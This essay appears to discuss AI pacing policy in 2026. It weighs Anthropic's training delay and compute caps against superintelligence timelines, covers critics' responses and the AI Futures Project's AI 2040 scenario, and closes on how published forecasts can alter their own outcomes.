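A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because each model helps build the next, so the setbacks accumulate. But each setback is small, since researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If they stopped all work for 60 days after each of ten models, the delay would be 600 days.

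The cap has a larger effect because it removes most of the computing power that the research uses. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. A cap of 15% would remove about three-quarters of that. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining the two measures, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect in the long run.

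All these figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from the same model. Gould and Bostock's run therefore checks the AI Futures Project's use of the model but not the model's equations.

### What else a delay can achieve

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because customers may get the next model six weeks late, which could lose Anthropic a lot of business even if its research hardly slows.

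The delay can also reduce risk without moving the date much. If better protection against theft takes six weeks to build, Anthropic can now have it in place before there is a new model to steal.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a similar effect. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Moving some of this power from customers to safety research early on does not delay new capabilities, and it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with more optimistic starting assumptions. The best rule tested that also reduced capabilities research lowered the probability by no more than one further percentage point.

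Those percentages depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce results, and nobody knows how quickly it will. But they show why Anthropic needs a conditional forecast of the harm as well as the date, and should not judge its options by days of delay alone.

### How much time safety needs

Amodei believes people can make AI's risks "very small" with the right choices. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because its benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

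The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help. He thinks America and China would probably have to agree to slow down together, because America's lead is much shorter than the time needed. His group would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

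The main question is therefore how long the safety work takes. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but on the available estimates his 60-day waiting period would add only about four months. The other limits he wants on the pace of AI would have to provide most of the extra time.

They disagree less about whether America can slow down at all without losing its lead. Amodei puts that lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which will count for more as AI does more of the work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack's argument would weaken if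 export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and America couldn't.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) answers that a company can limit this danger by resuming if other companies don't pause too. During the pause, its researchers could work on alignment and products.

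How others respond could easily matter more than the delay's direct effect. If Anthropic's delay had a 1% chance of leading every company to adopt the 15% cap, and the cap delayed dangerous AI by a year, that chance would add an average of 3.65 days, more than the two to three days from the delay itself. So far the response has been modest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

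### Doubts about motives and urgency

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that AI needs to slow down but doesn't trust Amodei and his peers to do it. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and that the regulations the company supports would give it an advantage. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have government penalties behind them. Karpf thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

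The November delay is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic will not make any sacrifice. It doesn't address the concern about enforcement, since Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. Larsen and Dean's plan would partly address this by having independent auditors verify how each company uses its computing power, although a voluntary audit still carries no penalty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's strategy rather than the motive behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field so that rivals copy its safety practices, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies racing. He adds that a company in second place can also set an example, as Amodei concedes.

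Others doubt the urgency. An article in Lawfare criticises blind faith that deep learning, the method behind current AI, will inevitably lead to superintelligence. Its argument implies that policy should differ if superintelligence arrives a decade later. Someone who holds this view has less reason to support an emergency pause, but can still support six weeks of security work, because it protects a valuable model whether or not superintelligence is near.

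### AI 2040: treating the date as a choice

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which governments choose when superintelligence arrives. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and then they all advance slowly together.

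Plan A says AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within 1 to 10 years, so 2040 is not its forecast for superintelligence. It describes itself as mainly a recommendation, but it does predict what would happen if governments carried out the plan. The scenario is therefore a long conditional forecast, and readers can dispute the predicted effects without first agreeing on how likely the deal is.

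Writing out the whole sequence also exposes weak points. The paper argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe a detailed, plausible future in which they succeed.

A campaigner deciding how hard to work for a plan, though, needs to estimate its chance of adoption as well as its effects. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%. A treaty that would cut the risk to 10% but has only a 5% chance of adoption reduces it by 2 percentage points on average, as does a domestic law that would cut it to 45% and has a 40% chance of adoption. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them into an international agreement.

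Governments that choose the date still need a forecast, because they have to choose before it is too late. The authors picked 2029 for the deal because a concrete scenario needs concrete dates. Four months later, they thought Top-Expert-Dominating AI could well arrive before 2028 without a slowdown. If that is right, a government that waits until 2029 may be too late to delay it.

### How forecasts change what they predict

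Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That doesn't show that the forecast changed any policy, but a forecast can affect whether it comes true if powerful people read it.

A warning about AI can slow its development. Amodei argued for slower progress partly because he feared a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. If companies respond well and no such swarm appears, his warning will look like a false alarm.

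A forecast can also speed up AI development. The Lawfare article warns that leaders who expect a contest for superintelligence to be decided within a few years could rationalise almost anything to win it. It compares this with the domino theory, the Cold War fear that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. That fear helped draw America into the Vietnam War.

These reactions make it hard to publish a single accurate probability. Suppose AGI would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the published forecast were 0%, and every 10 points added to the forecast makes people cautious enough to lower the true chance by 4 points. If *q* is the published probability, the true one is 0.60 − 0.4*q*. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 36%, but revising the forecast to 36% raises it to about 46%. The published and true probabilities match only when the forecast is about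 43%.

If people respond by racing instead, the true chance might be 0.40 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the forecast. A forecast of 40% then raises the true chance to 52%, and the only accurate forecast is about 57%.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by publishing separate probabilities for a world that slows AI development and one that doesn't. A reader's decision to slow down then changes which forecast applies, but not the forecasts themselves. This doesn't work perfectly, because an early forecast date can also attract investment that speeds up AI in both cases.

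Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A forecaster whose date passes without AGI can always say that somebody slowed down. Estimating how much each measure delays AI limits this excuse. If no Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived by the end of 2028, a forecaster cannot blame the miss on a six-week delay that moved the date by two to three days and a 14-day wait that moved it by two weeks.
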